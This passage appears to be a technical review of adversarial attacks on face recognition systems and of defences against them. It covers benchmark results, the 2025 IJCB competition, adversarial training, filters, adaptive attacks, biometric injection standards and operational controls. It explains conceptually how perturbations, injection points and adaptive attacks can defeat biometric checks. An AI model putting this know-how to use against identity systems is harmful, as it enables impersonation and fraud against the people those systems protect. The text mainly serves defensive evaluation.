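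In 2018, *Invisible Mask* used infrared light on the face instead, with FaceNet as the network and LFW as the source of faces. Many cameras can detect infrared but people cannot see it, so bystanders would not notice the attack. The LFW results are simulated, so they can show only how many pairs of people have a suitable pattern of light in principle. Testing whether the light can actually produce that pattern requires a person in front of a camera.

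### What camera tests have measured

The 2024 survey covers 40 papers on physical attacks published since 2016. It cites 26 of them for laboratory tests, in which researchers control the lighting, camera position and distance, and only four for tests of complete systems, such as phone unlocking, in uncontrolled conditions. LFW appears in 19 of the papers, more than any other dataset, which means much of the research on physical attacks also relies on digital tests.

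The survey lists two problems among the field's main difficulties: turning a computed pattern into a real object and then back into a digital picture, and transferring an attack to unknown systems. A worn attack on a commercial system has to overcome both at once, and good results on each separately don't guarantee success on the two combined.

Le Roux and colleagues' camera test, which used an everyday object as the trigger, suggests that worn attacks can be fragile. Success dropped steeply when the two photographs came from different days, and lighting, pose and the person's appearance could all have contributed. The attacker had also tampered with the network beforehand, which should make the task easier than impersonating someone on an untouched system.

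Camera tests also involve few people. The volunteers' test of the disguised enrolment used 25 pairs of people, and at that size a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Taking hundreds of video frames of the same few people does not reduce this margin much, because the frames are nearly identical.

An attacker's chance of getting in also depends on how the system combines frames. Suppose each frame has a 20% chance of matching the target, and the frames are independent. A door that opens if any of five frames matches would let the attacker in 67% of the time, while one that requires all five to match would open about three times in 10,000. Real frames are not independent, so the two figures would be closer together, but the success rate per frame still can't be treated as the success rate per visit.

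## Testing defences against adversarial faces: the 2025 IJCB competition and related trials

An operator who expects altered faces can retrain the network on such faces, clean each picture before it reaches the network, or reject pictures that look altered. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) in which teams tried all three defences. Teams had to detect altered pictures in one track and recognise people despite the changes in the other, called resilience.

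### What the teams were up against

The organisers gave the teams photographs from LFW and CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity pictures, along with copies altered by ten attack methods. Most of these methods follow a gradient in small steps, as PGD does, and several add momentum or random resizing. One uses an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients.

The final test used four attacks on visa-style photographs that the organisers had withheld. Two, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, compute noise from gradients. The third covers the face with a grid of black lines, and the fourth corrupts the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible marks. The paper at one point calls all four attacks unseen, but PI-FGSM was also among the ten training attacks, so only three were new to the teams.

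The organisers computed the noise on a public ArcFace network that was not in the competition, so the results measure how well each defence resists transferred attacks, not attacks designed against it.

### Detecting altered pictures

A detector can miss an altered picture or flag a clean one, and biometric standards call the rates of these errors APCER and BPCER, respectively. The organisers also reported the AUC and the F1 score. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random altered picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The F1 score combines the share of altered pictures that were flagged with the share of flagged pictures that were actually altered. The organisers ranked the submissions on each measure and added up the ranks.

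| Submission | Altered pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

The winner, BioLab-0, is a small convolutional network designed to detect fine-grained noise. Its developers trained it to identify which of the ten attacks had produced a picture, then added the ten scores to get a single suspicion score. BioLab-1 has the same design but a different training time and alarm threshold. Its AUC is almost identical, yet it flags five times as many clean pictures, so most of the extra false alarms probably come from the threshold.

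False alarms matter more in practice than in the competition, because real attacks are rare. If one picture in 10,000 were altered, then in a million pictures BioLab-0 would catch nearly all of the 100 altered ones but also flag about 34,700 clean ones. Team-Roma's detector would catch about 91 altered pictures and flag about 4,300 clean ones. It may suit a bank better if every alarm means a phone call to a customer.

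The black grid was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUC fell to 0.77 on it, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. The top detectors identified the corrupted-bits attack almost perfectly, although it was just as new to them. Prior exposure to an attack therefore seems to matter less than whether the attack leaves the kind of trace the detector was trained on.

An attacker can also redraw a face with an image generator, which leaves different traces than adding noise does. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that detectors often generalise poorly to unfamiliar generators, and that an attacker with access to the detector can evade it. Rejecting every edited picture would also turn away honest users who had only applied a beauty filter.

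### Recognising people despite the changes

For the resilience track, the organisers combined the attack success rate (ASR) with the equal error rate (EER):

$$\text{robustness score} = (1-\mathrm{EER})\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

A system that tossed a coin for every pair would have an EER and an ASR of 50% and score 0.25. The table shows the best entry from each team. The first row gives the EER on unaltered pictures, and the next six give attack success rates.

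| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures (EER) | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, corrupted bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
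| Overall robustness score | 0.512 | 0.424 | 0.239 |

The winner, Team-Roma, blurred each picture slightly before computing its embedding with a FaceNet-style model, an Inception-ResNet trained on CASIA-WebFace. The Gradient Ascent team removed noise with a large restoration network and then recognised the face with a ResNet-50 variant. SaeidUCC used adversarial training.

The organisers credit the blur with much of Team-Roma's success against gradient-based noise, but they did not test the same FaceNet without it. Noise computed on one network often transfers poorly to FaceNet, so the change of network may explain the 6.1% as much as the blur does. Team-Roma also started from a much more accurate network. That network was pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, which seems to conflict with the organisers' statement that all models were trained only on the data they provided.

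SaeidUCC's result provides little evidence about adversarial training, because its network got 39% of unaltered pairs wrong and an attack could not reduce its accuracy much further. Its robustness score on the black grid, 0.264, was the best of the three teams but about what random guessing would get.

The organisers conclude that defences cope much worse with new attacks than with known ones, but the resilience results only partly support this. PI-FGSM, the one attack the teams had been given, beat Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent more often than the unfamiliar SI-FGSM did. The grid and the corrupted bits, which damage the picture directly without relying on a gradient, caused the large failures.

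The organisers also conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging for every team, but SaeidUCC's figures show the opposite. They do not state the threshold used for the success rates, although it affects the comparison. They recommend adversarial training on a wider range of attacks, including ones that do not use gradients, and systems that combine detection with robust recognition.

### Training on altered faces

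Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Yang and colleagues write the objective for face networks as

$$\min_{\omega,\,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert \eta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\ y_i,\ W\big)$$

$f_\omega$ is the network with weights $\omega$, $W$ holds the weight vectors of the classification head, and $\eta_i$ is the change to photograph $x_i$ of person $y_i$. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change within the bound that raises the loss $\ell$ most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed photographs. In practice, the software runs a few PGD steps on each batch and then updates the weights. Yang and colleagues used nine steps, so each update takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

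Yang and colleagues' benchmark, RobFR, was the largest comparison of its kind in 2020, with 15 undefended networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services. Among the undefended networks, the more accurate ones were not much more robust. FaceNet was less accurate on LFW pairs than one of the ArcFace networks (99.2% against 99.7%), but a 20-step impersonation attack needed a slightly larger change to the image to fool it (a median of 1.31 out of 255, against 1.25). Yang and colleagues found that a network's architecture mattered more than its loss function, and that larger networks tended to resist attacks better. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) still used the defended networks as targets, attacking them on LFW.

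With adversarial training, a 20-step attack needed a median change of about 10 out of 255, compared with at most 1.8 for any undefended network. But accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs was 91.3%, while the best undefended networks reached 99.7%. On LFW's 6,000 pairs, that is about 520 errors instead of about 20. Combining adversarial training with losses designed for face recognition lowered accuracy further, to between 85.0% and 88.9%.

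Kilany and Mahfouz attribute such losses to distortions of the embedding space and present TRADES as a way to strike a better balance. This variant combines the ordinary loss on clean pictures with a penalty for changes in the output. In RobFR it made little difference. Accuracy was 91.0%, and the changes needed to fool the model were only slightly larger.

A second weakness is that the network learns to resist the changes used in training but may still be fooled by others. Tong and colleagues tested this in FACESEC with DOA, which retrains a network on faces partly covered by a rectangle with an adversarial pattern. They applied DOA to all five of their closed-set networks, then ran dodging attacks with glasses frames, stickers and face masks.

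On FaceNet, retraining cut the mask attack's success rate from 100% to 24% but was considerably less effective against glasses and stickers. The retrained VGGFace withstood more than 70% of the glasses and sticker attacks but remained very vulnerable to masks. On four of the five networks, the mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Testing FaceNet only with masks, or VGGFace only with glasses, would therefore greatly overstate how well DOA works. Tong and colleagues do not report how the retraining affected accuracy on unaltered faces.

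Shapira and colleagues tried to cover a broader class of changes. Their attack, BoundStyle, rebuilds a photograph in the image generator StyleGAN3, then adjusts the generator's latent code to change attributes such as apparent age, pose and lighting until the face recognition network no longer recognises the person. Their defence, StyleAT, fine-tunes a trained recognition network on a mixture of clean faces, edited faces, and edited faces with added noise.

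On LFW, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.01, an undefended ResNet recognised 70.8% of people after a moderate edit, while a ResNet retrained as a defence recognised 84.3%. With the strongest edits, the figures fell to 39.5% and 50.7%, although human viewers also had much more trouble matching these faces. On VGG-Face, a second dataset, retraining improved recognition by less than one percentage point against the strongest edits.

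StyleAT did not reduce accuracy on clean faces. The retrained ResNet recognised 99.5% of LFW pairs and the original 99.1%, a difference of one pair out of 216. The test is small but large enough to rule out a loss like the one in RobFR. The test also included DOA, which made the networks more vulnerable to most of the BoundStyle edits, by up to six points.

### Cleaning the picture first

Operators can avoid retraining by transforming every picture before it reaches the network. The simplest transformations discard fine detail, which may also remove the adversarial noise. JPEG compression drops some of the finest variation, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels.

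In the master's thesis *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (University of Turku, 2026), Mahmoudifar tested all four on the public FaceNet model trained on VGGFace2. He used 400 pairs of photographs that the system had judged correctly, half of them showing one person twice, and attacked one photograph in each pair with seven-step PGD.

| Transformation | Correct on clean pairs | Correct under PGD |
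|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.5% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.0% | 55.5% |
| 4-bit colour | 99.0% | 51.8% |
| 3×3 median filter | 99.75% | 50.8% |

All four helped, with little loss of clean accuracy. Unlike the competition, this experiment includes the same FaceNet without blur, and blurring raised accuracy under attack by 21.5 points.

Filters do little against an attack that does not rely on fine noise. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, no filter improved recognition of BoundStyle faces by more than six points. The same filters raised recognition of DiffPrivate faces by up to 31.5 points. DiffPrivate is also a generator-based attack, but it apparently adds faint noise along with the visible edit.

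Purification replaces the filter with an image generator. DiffPure, the version that Shapira and colleagues tested, adds random noise to the picture to mask the attack, then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a clean face. It raised recognition by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to six points against BoundStyle, possibly because the generator processed the edited face as if it were clean and lost some of the person's remaining detail in the reconstruction.

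Kilany and Mahfouz describe FaceGuard, which combines a detector with purification and leaves the recognition network unchanged. They report high detection accuracy and no loss for legitimate users, but such a module can fail in the same ways as the detector and the purification step it combines.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. If the system applies a transformation $T$ before computing the embedding $e$, an impersonator includes $T$ in the calculation:

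$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ d\big(e(T(x+\delta)),\ e(T(x_t))\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the target's photograph and $d$ the distance between embeddings. For a blur this is easy, since the gradient passes straight through the averaging. Rounding colours is different. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary attack stalls. The picture may still be vulnerable, and the attacker can find out by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when computing the gradient. Mahmoudifar cites earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, who showed that several defences which had looked strong failed against attacks adapted to them. For a detector, the attacker can add its suspicion score to the quantity being minimised.

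Adversarial training has no separate component to work around. An attack that uses the retrained network's own gradients already takes the defence into account.

Shapira and colleagues tested a RepVGG network on LFW with and without the StyleAT defence. The undefended network recognised 38.0% of faces after the strongest DiffPrivate attack. The StyleAT version recognised 88.9% when they computed the attack on the undefended network, but 50.0% when they computed it on the StyleAT version itself. The gain from the defence shrank from 51 points to 12, so about three-quarters of the apparent protection depended on the attacker using the undefended network.

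| Trial | Defence | Did the attack account for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tremoço and colleagues | All submissions | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Adversarial training | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | JPEG, bit-depth reduction, random changes | Not described |
| Tong and colleagues | DOA | Apparently |
| Shapira and colleagues | StyleAT and DOA | Yes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Filters and DiffPure | No |
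| Mahmoudifar | Four filters | No |

In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues compare the DOA results with those of their full-knowledge attacks, which suggests that the attacker also had full access to the retrained networks. None of the trials includes a clearly adaptive test of a filter, a purifier or a detector, so their figures are best treated as upper limits on the protection these defences give.

RobFR suggests that filters can be fragile. With JPEG compression, the 20-step attack needed a median change of 2.77 out of 255 for dodging, more than on any undefended network. But against Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that works, the network with JPEG was no harder to fool than several networks without it.

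Adaptive attacks take time and usually need access to the system's internals, which a buyer may not have. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, offer RobFace, a fixed set of altered faces that anyone can run through a finished system. They chose pictures that tend to fool networks they weren't made for, in a combination whose results correlate with those of direct attacks. They report that testing is more than 200 times faster. They can also vary the pictures with a secret random seed to stop developers from tuning a system to the test.

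Such a suite is useful for comparing versions of one product or products from several suppliers, but it cannot adapt to the defence being tested because its pictures are made before the test. A defence that mainly blocks transferred noise could do well on RobFace and still fail against someone who attacks it directly.

### Reading one result closely

Mahmoudifar tested JPEG compression on pairs that the system had classified correctly without it. With compression, the system was correct on 59.3% of pairs under attack, which appears to be a large gain, and on 99.5% of clean pairs. It made two errors on the 400 clean pairs, both on pairs of different people that matched only after compression. On the full test set, the system was correct 91.7% of the time without compression, and the thesis gives no such figure with JPEG.

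Accuracy under attack rose from 34.0% without JPEG to 59.3% with it, a difference of about 101 of the 400 pairs, which is far more than chance would explain. If the attacker leaves alone the pairs that the system already gets wrong, accuracy over the whole test set would be around 31% without JPEG and 54% with it. These percentages also combine two kinds of error. Without JPEG, the attack made 82.5% of the different-person pairs match, which is the error that mostly matters for a door lock, but stopped only 49.5% of the same-person pairs from matching.

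The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.227, set at the equal error rate on the validation set. On the test set, about 8% of pairs of unaltered photos of different people counted as matches. Accuracy at 0.227 does not measure how well either kind of attack would work at a stricter threshold.

JPEG compression involves no training, so it could not have been fitted to PGD as a detector can be fitted to the attacks it is trained on. More importantly, the attacker in this test did not know about the compression. The changes were also very small. Mahmoudifar's bound of 0.010 applies to pixel values between −1 and 1, which makes it about 1.3 out of 255, a sixth of the bound in FACESEC. With JPEG in RobFR, attacks succeeded on half of the pairs with changes of less than 3 out of 255.

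JPEG compression still cut the attack's success rate from 66% to 40% in a narrower case, with a lenient threshold, very faint noise and an attacker unaware of the compression.

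## What these attacks mean for identity systems

The harm from an attack depends on how often it succeeds and on what the system does with a match. Suppose an attacker has a universal targeted perturbation that makes a network recognise nearly every face as one woman, Anna. (SAP-DIFF came close to this on FaceNet, with visible patches and a lenient threshold.) The attacker might add the perturbation only to their own pictures, or might control a camera's output and add it to everyone's. The four cases below are hypothetical.

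### When everyone looks like Anna

A bank app compares a selfie with the embedding stored for the account. A change that moves faces towards Anna's embedding lets an attacker log in as Anna, and it would work for anyone else who used it. It doesn't give access to other customers' accounts. Anna or her bank loses the money. Anna gets no warning from her own logins, which keep working, but the bank's log would show successful logins from unfamiliar devices, and any selfies the bank kept would show strangers. To unlock a phone by face, a thief would need the phone as well as the change, and the only record might be on the phone.

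If the attacker altered every customer's selfie, for instance through a tampered copy of the app, most customers would stop matching their own records. The bank would probably hear from locked-out customers long before it noticed anything odd about Anna's account.

In a watchlist search, someone who alters only their own image sets off an alert in Anna's name, mainly a way to harass her. An attacker who controls a camera feed is a more serious threat, because every passer-by then triggers an alert for Anna. Officers may stop innocent people, and Anna's file fills up with false sightings. The logs would place her at two distant stations within minutes, or at one camera dozens of times an hour. A wanted man could also walk past unnoticed, since a system that reports only the closest match would report Anna instead of him. The UK government is setting technical thresholds for police use of live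 face recognition from real-world tests, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*. Thresholds chosen on unaltered faces limit ordinary false matches, but a strong perturbation could still push a match score past them.

A passport office or welfare programme may search each new applicant's face against everyone already enrolled, to catch people who register twice. If every applicant matches Anna, the office rejects them or sends them all to manual review. The applicants wait for their documents or benefits, and Anna is suspected of holding several identities. A fraudster who wants to register twice would normally try dodging, so that the search misses their first record, but matching Anna could also work. A reviewer who sees only the closest match may see that Anna plainly isn't the applicant, dismiss the alert and never see the earlier record.

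The problem could also be Anna's record. One of NEC's altered photographs, once enrolled, could match many applicants who had altered nothing, at least at a lenient threshold. The office could take a new photograph of Anna and run the searches again. If the matches stop, the old record was probably the cause.

An office door that uses a closed-set classifier without a reject rule matches every stranger to some employee, so it may open for a stranger even without an attack. A perturbation lets the attacker choose which employee to impersonate, and therefore which rooms they can enter. If the attacker impersonates Anna and steals from her employer, Anna gets the blame because the entry log records her as present. The log might also show her entering twice without leaving, or arriving while she is on holiday, which could reveal the impersonation. If the attacker alters every camera image to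 match Anna, the log shows her arriving 200 times in a morning and none of her colleagues arriving.

### In front of the camera or behind it

To change individual pixels, the attacker has to control the image data. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), from the European standards body CEN, defines an injection attack as replacing the sample from the capture device with another one before the system extracts features. For a face network, that means before it computes the embedding. The replacement may be a "modified biometric sample", altered to impersonate a victim or to hide the original characteristics, so a selfie with adversarial noise fits the definition. Patterned glasses are a presentation attack, because the attacker shows them to the camera and does not alter the image data.

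Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium said in a talk that an attacker can inject data at three places: in the camera feed, within the app or device, or between the app and the remote service (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026). People who log in from home control their own phone or laptop, so they can reach two of these places. At an office door or a border gate, the attacker would have to get at the camera's connection or software. According to experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB), border systems generally resist presentation attacks better than other systems do, but their growing reliance on digital transmission could expose them to injection (Biometric Update, *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*).

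ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, show that both kinds of attack can be used in remote identity checks against the video of the identity document as well as the video of the face.

Backdooring a network is neither a presentation attack nor an injection attack. Slides by Carta, who edited the CEN specification, list tampering with the signal processor, the comparator and the stored records as separate points of attack, outside the scope of both the presentation and the injection standards. An insider who enrols in disguise does carry out a presentation attack, but a check that runs only when someone seeks entry is too late to keep the disguised record out of the system.

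### What a liveness check looks for

A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. A printed photo is flat, and a video replayed on a screen may show glare or the screen's pixels. An injected video has no such traces because it bypasses the camera. CEN notes that the ISO/IEC 30107 standards for presentation attacks cover only attacks on the capture device.

Liveness checks also miss some of the attacks they are meant to catch. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). In the first round, the median system for detecting presentation attacks caught 53% of attempts with the most successful attack object, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Allgrove calls such systems "fairly mature"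 and effective. The two assessments are compatible because the 53% describes the worst case, not the average, but a determined attacker will look for the worst case.

Selfie matching looked much stronger in the DHS trial, where it stopped 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts, leaving roughly 800 successes. Altered faces don't appear in the account of the trial, so the figure is best read as a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 10,000 for zero-effort impostors.

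Defences against injection attacks can check how an image arrived or the image itself. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), the proposal for an international standard, lists secure channels and detection of virtual sensors under the first approach, and challenges to the user, randomness and searches for artefacts under the second.

Adversarial noise may get past some checks that would stop a deepfake. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher who spoke alongside Allgrove, described a check that shows random shapes on the user's screen and looks for their reflections in the eyes. A deepfake would have to reproduce each reflection in real time. An attacker who adds faint noise to live video of their own face has real eyes that reflect the shapes, so in principle they should pass. The noise might still disrupt the check, and only a test could settle that. A search for artefacts could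 catch the noise if its developers had trained it on similar noise. Checks on the camera and the channel look like the better protection because they don't depend on what the picture shows.

### What official tests covered in late 2026

| Test or rule | Attacks covered | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Masks, printed photos, screens and other objects shown to the camera | Pixel changes are out of scope; worn patterns could count |
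| CEN/TS 18099 | Injected samples, including modified ones | Fit the definition; published accounts of evaluations don't name them |
| ISO/IEC 25456 (draft) | Nearly the same scope as CEN/TS 18099 | As for CEN/TS 18099 |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Injection and forged media | Fit the definition of injection; the examples are forgeries and morphs |
| FIDO certification | Presentation attacks and, since a recent change, injection | Trade reports don't mention them |
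| ETSI TS 119 461 | Presentation and injection, through laboratory tests | The rules on face capture don't name them |
| DHS RIVR-2 | False documents, impostors, presentation attacks and deepfakes | The announced tracks don't include them |

Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, laboratories report missed attacks separately for each type of attack object. A low miss rate for silicone masks therefore does not show whether a system detects glasses with an adversarial pattern, which need their own test.

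ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets the strictest deadline. Its rules apply to trust service providers, such as companies that issue certificates for legally recognised electronic signatures. When these providers check faces remotely, ETSI (2025) requires an accredited laboratory to test their injection detection under CEN/TS 18099 and their presentation attack detection under ISO/IEC 19989-3 before the end of 2026. Providers must repeat the tests at least every two years. The rules also cover matcher performance (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). ETSI suggests NIST's one-to-one results as a reference for good performance, which come from tests on ordinary photographs.

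The ETSI wording leaves some doubt about whether adversarial noise is covered. One clause requires protection against injecting "a previously recorded or artificially generated video stream". Live video of the attacker's own face with noise added is arguably neither. Another clause requires means of detecting an "artificially generated or manipulated face appearance", which seems to cover it, although the accompanying note mentions deepfakes. A provider could plausibly meet the deadline without anyone testing its system against adversarial noise.

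In a CEN evaluation, the certifier CLR Cert tested the Android software of Persona, an identity verification company, with at least 15 types of injected material and at least three injection methods. Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard* lists deepfakes, AI-generated faces and spliced video clips among the material. It doesn't list adversarial noise, but the list is incomplete, so the tests may have included it.

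CEN evaluations rate each attack by the effort it takes, including time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the laboratory iBeta recalled that level 2 covers attacks with a weight of up to 39 and level 3 those up to 49. A white-box attack needs expertise and a copy of the network, so it might score too high to be included in the test. A universal perturbation is harder to rate because it takes a lot of effort to find but very little to reuse, and CEN considers both finding a weakness and exploiting it.

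CEN also distinguishes a test of the injection detector from a test of the full system, which includes the face comparison. The full-system test is more informative for adversarial faces, because a test of the detector alone would show whether it flagged the altered picture but not whether the picture would have matched Anna.

Certification has picked up as the deadline approaches. By November 2026, CLR Labs had certified products from Veridas, Innovatrics and ShareID to CEN's High level, according to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*. Services that enrol people in the EU's new digital identity wallets also need High-level certification, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes, EUDI*. The international version will take longer. The ISO/IEC ballot text gives 1 July 2027 as its latest target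 date, while in 2026 Allgrove expected a mature standard to take almost another two years.

In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for proving identity online, and NIST lists controls for injection attacks and forged media among the changes in this revision, SP 800-63-4. NIST's glossary entry *injection attack* defines the term as supplying "untrusted biometric information or media" to a program or process, which is broad enough to include an adversarial selfie. The controls may be narrower than this definition. iProov (2025), which sells liveness technology, reads the guidelines as requiring certain remote checks to look for signs of AI-generated content and deepfakes. A detector built for generated faces would not necessarily flag a real face with faint noise. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has added injection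 detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, has added requirements on injection attacks to its certification of biometric components. Version 5.0 of its requirements for face verification also calls for more test subjects at Level 2 and lower limits on false acceptances and false rejections, to match NIST's guidelines more closely. More subjects give a better estimate of the FMR, but the FMR is measured only on unaltered faces.

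In September 2026, DHS announced a second round of RIVR testing, which extends the trials to AI-generated documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). DHS plans to ask each company that enters a detector in the deepfake test for 1,000 deepfake images that its own detector catches but others may miss. DHS could collect adversarial faces in a similar way, although an image made to fool one company's network might not fool another's.

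### The fraud that investigators describe

Reported attacks use simpler methods. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) covers a taxonomy of selfie fraud that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched in September 2026. According to Persona, their research found that injection attacks more often show a real face than an AI-generated one, and that most use basic virtual-camera setups. Persona sells protection against these attacks, but the finding hardly helps it sell that protection, since it makes the typical attacker look less sophisticated. Allgrove lists replays and deepfakes as the usual injected material, and mentions an online community of 45,000 users that shares information about injection.

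None of these accounts mentions adversarial perturbations, but this is only weak evidence that criminals don't use them. If a log records only "accept" or "reject", a successful attack would look like an ordinary login, and an investigator would need the submitted picture to tell them apart.

Adversarial noise is also likely to be rare because an attacker who can inject pictures and has a photograph of Anna can inject Anna's face without a copy of the network or any calculation. Noise becomes more attractive when a system is good at rejecting recordings and deepfakes, because the attacker can add it to live video of their own face. Better deepfake detection could therefore make adversarial attacks more common, although this is speculation.

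A deepfake can fool a person without fooling a face recognition network, the reverse of what adversarial noise can do. Schuckers' group found that most of the fakes in the benchmark datasets used to train detectors did not match the person they were supposed to show. In her laboratory, one face-swapping app produced a match in every frame of the target video, while another app's output looked convincing at a glance but matched in none.

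Yambay called a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong a turning point in how seriously organisations take the threat, though that fraud deceived an employee on a video call, not a face recognition system. Forecasts of the total number of injection attacks are of little use. One Biometric Update article gives more than 4 billion attacks by 2028 and another gives just over 300 million in 2028, although both cite the same 2026 market report, which Biometric Update produced with Goode Intelligence.

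Fraudsters can also use a low-tech method, blending two or more faces into one morphed photo that matches several people. Each of them may then pass as the holder of a document with that photo. ETSI warns that some countries let applicants bring their own photo for a passport or identity card. It recommends software to detect morphs but does not require it.

### Controls outside the network

| Control | Helps against | Leaves open |
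|---|---|---|
| Trusted capture | Injected pictures, whatever they show | Worn objects, disguised enrolments, backdoored networks |
| Attempt limits | Attacks that rarely work on the first try | A perturbation that usually works |
| Second factor | False matches at a login or a door | Watchlists and duplicate checks |
| Human review | Noise that leaves the attacker's own face visible | Deepfakes and redrawn faces that resemble the victim |
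| Alerts on repeated matches | Many uses of one change | A single theft |

Trusted capture means the service can verify that a picture came from a real camera, through approved software, and that nobody changed it on the way. The service can never be certain of this on a customer's own phone, because the customer may have modified it. ETSI lets the capture take place on the applicant's device but requires the comparison and decision to happen in an environment the provider controls. The app's supplier and the bank also need to agree on who protects each part of the picture's route to the service. Allgrove said that vendors do not take a consistent view of where their responsibility ends.

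Attempt limits work best against attacks with a low success rate, such as master faces. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would get in 23% of the time with five tries and 79% with 30. At 50% per try, the attacker would get in 97% of the time with five tries, so a limit does little to stop a strong perturbation. ETSI requires a limit on retries during face capture but sets no number. Paik and colleagues note that a system may restore the allowed tries periodically or after a successful login, so the account owner's logins could keep giving the attacker more tries.

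With a second factor, such as a PIN or a registered device, a false match alone cannot open the account. The second factor has to be independent of the face check. A PIN adds almost nothing if anyone who passes the face check can reset it. Watchlist cameras and duplicate checks cannot use a second factor, because passers-by do not stop to enter a PIN and people being checked for duplicates have no account yet.

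Human review is unusually effective against faint noise. A reviewer who compares the submitted selfie with Anna's photograph will see two different people, whatever the network's score. This only works if the service kept the pictures and the reviewer looks at them before trusting the score. ETSI notes that the applicable rules may require, allow or forbid keeping images of applicants. It strongly encourages providers to combine automated and manual checks, and it requires staff who compare faces to be trained at least once a year and to follow a defined list of facial features. A bank can't review every login this way, but it could review those that look unusual.

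Repeated matches to one identity are a good reason to start a review. Suppose a watchlist has 1,000 people, the cameras see 10,000 faces a day and the FMR is 1 in a million. The system would produce about 10 false alerts a day, or 0.01 per listed person. If false matches were independent, the chance of three or more for the same person in one day would be about

$$\frac{0.01^3}{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

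Across all 1,000 people, this would happen about once in 17 years. In practice, false matches cluster because some people's embeddings lie in crowded areas, and a listed person may really pass several cameras, so the operator would have to set the limit from past data. But a perturbation that worked on half the faces at a camera with 1,000 visitors a day would produce 500 alerts a day for one person, far above any sensible limit.

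A login service can count the devices that open one account and compare the selfies they submitted. It should compare them with a different network, because the perturbation may have pushed all the selfies towards the same embedding in the original network. If the selfies match the account holder and one another on the original network but not on the second, someone has probably altered them. This test would miss a perturbation that works on both networks, though a person could still notice that the selfies show different people.

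An alert should lead to a review, not an automatic block on the identity. Otherwise, an attacker could lock Anna out of her account or stop her at every door by producing matches in her name.
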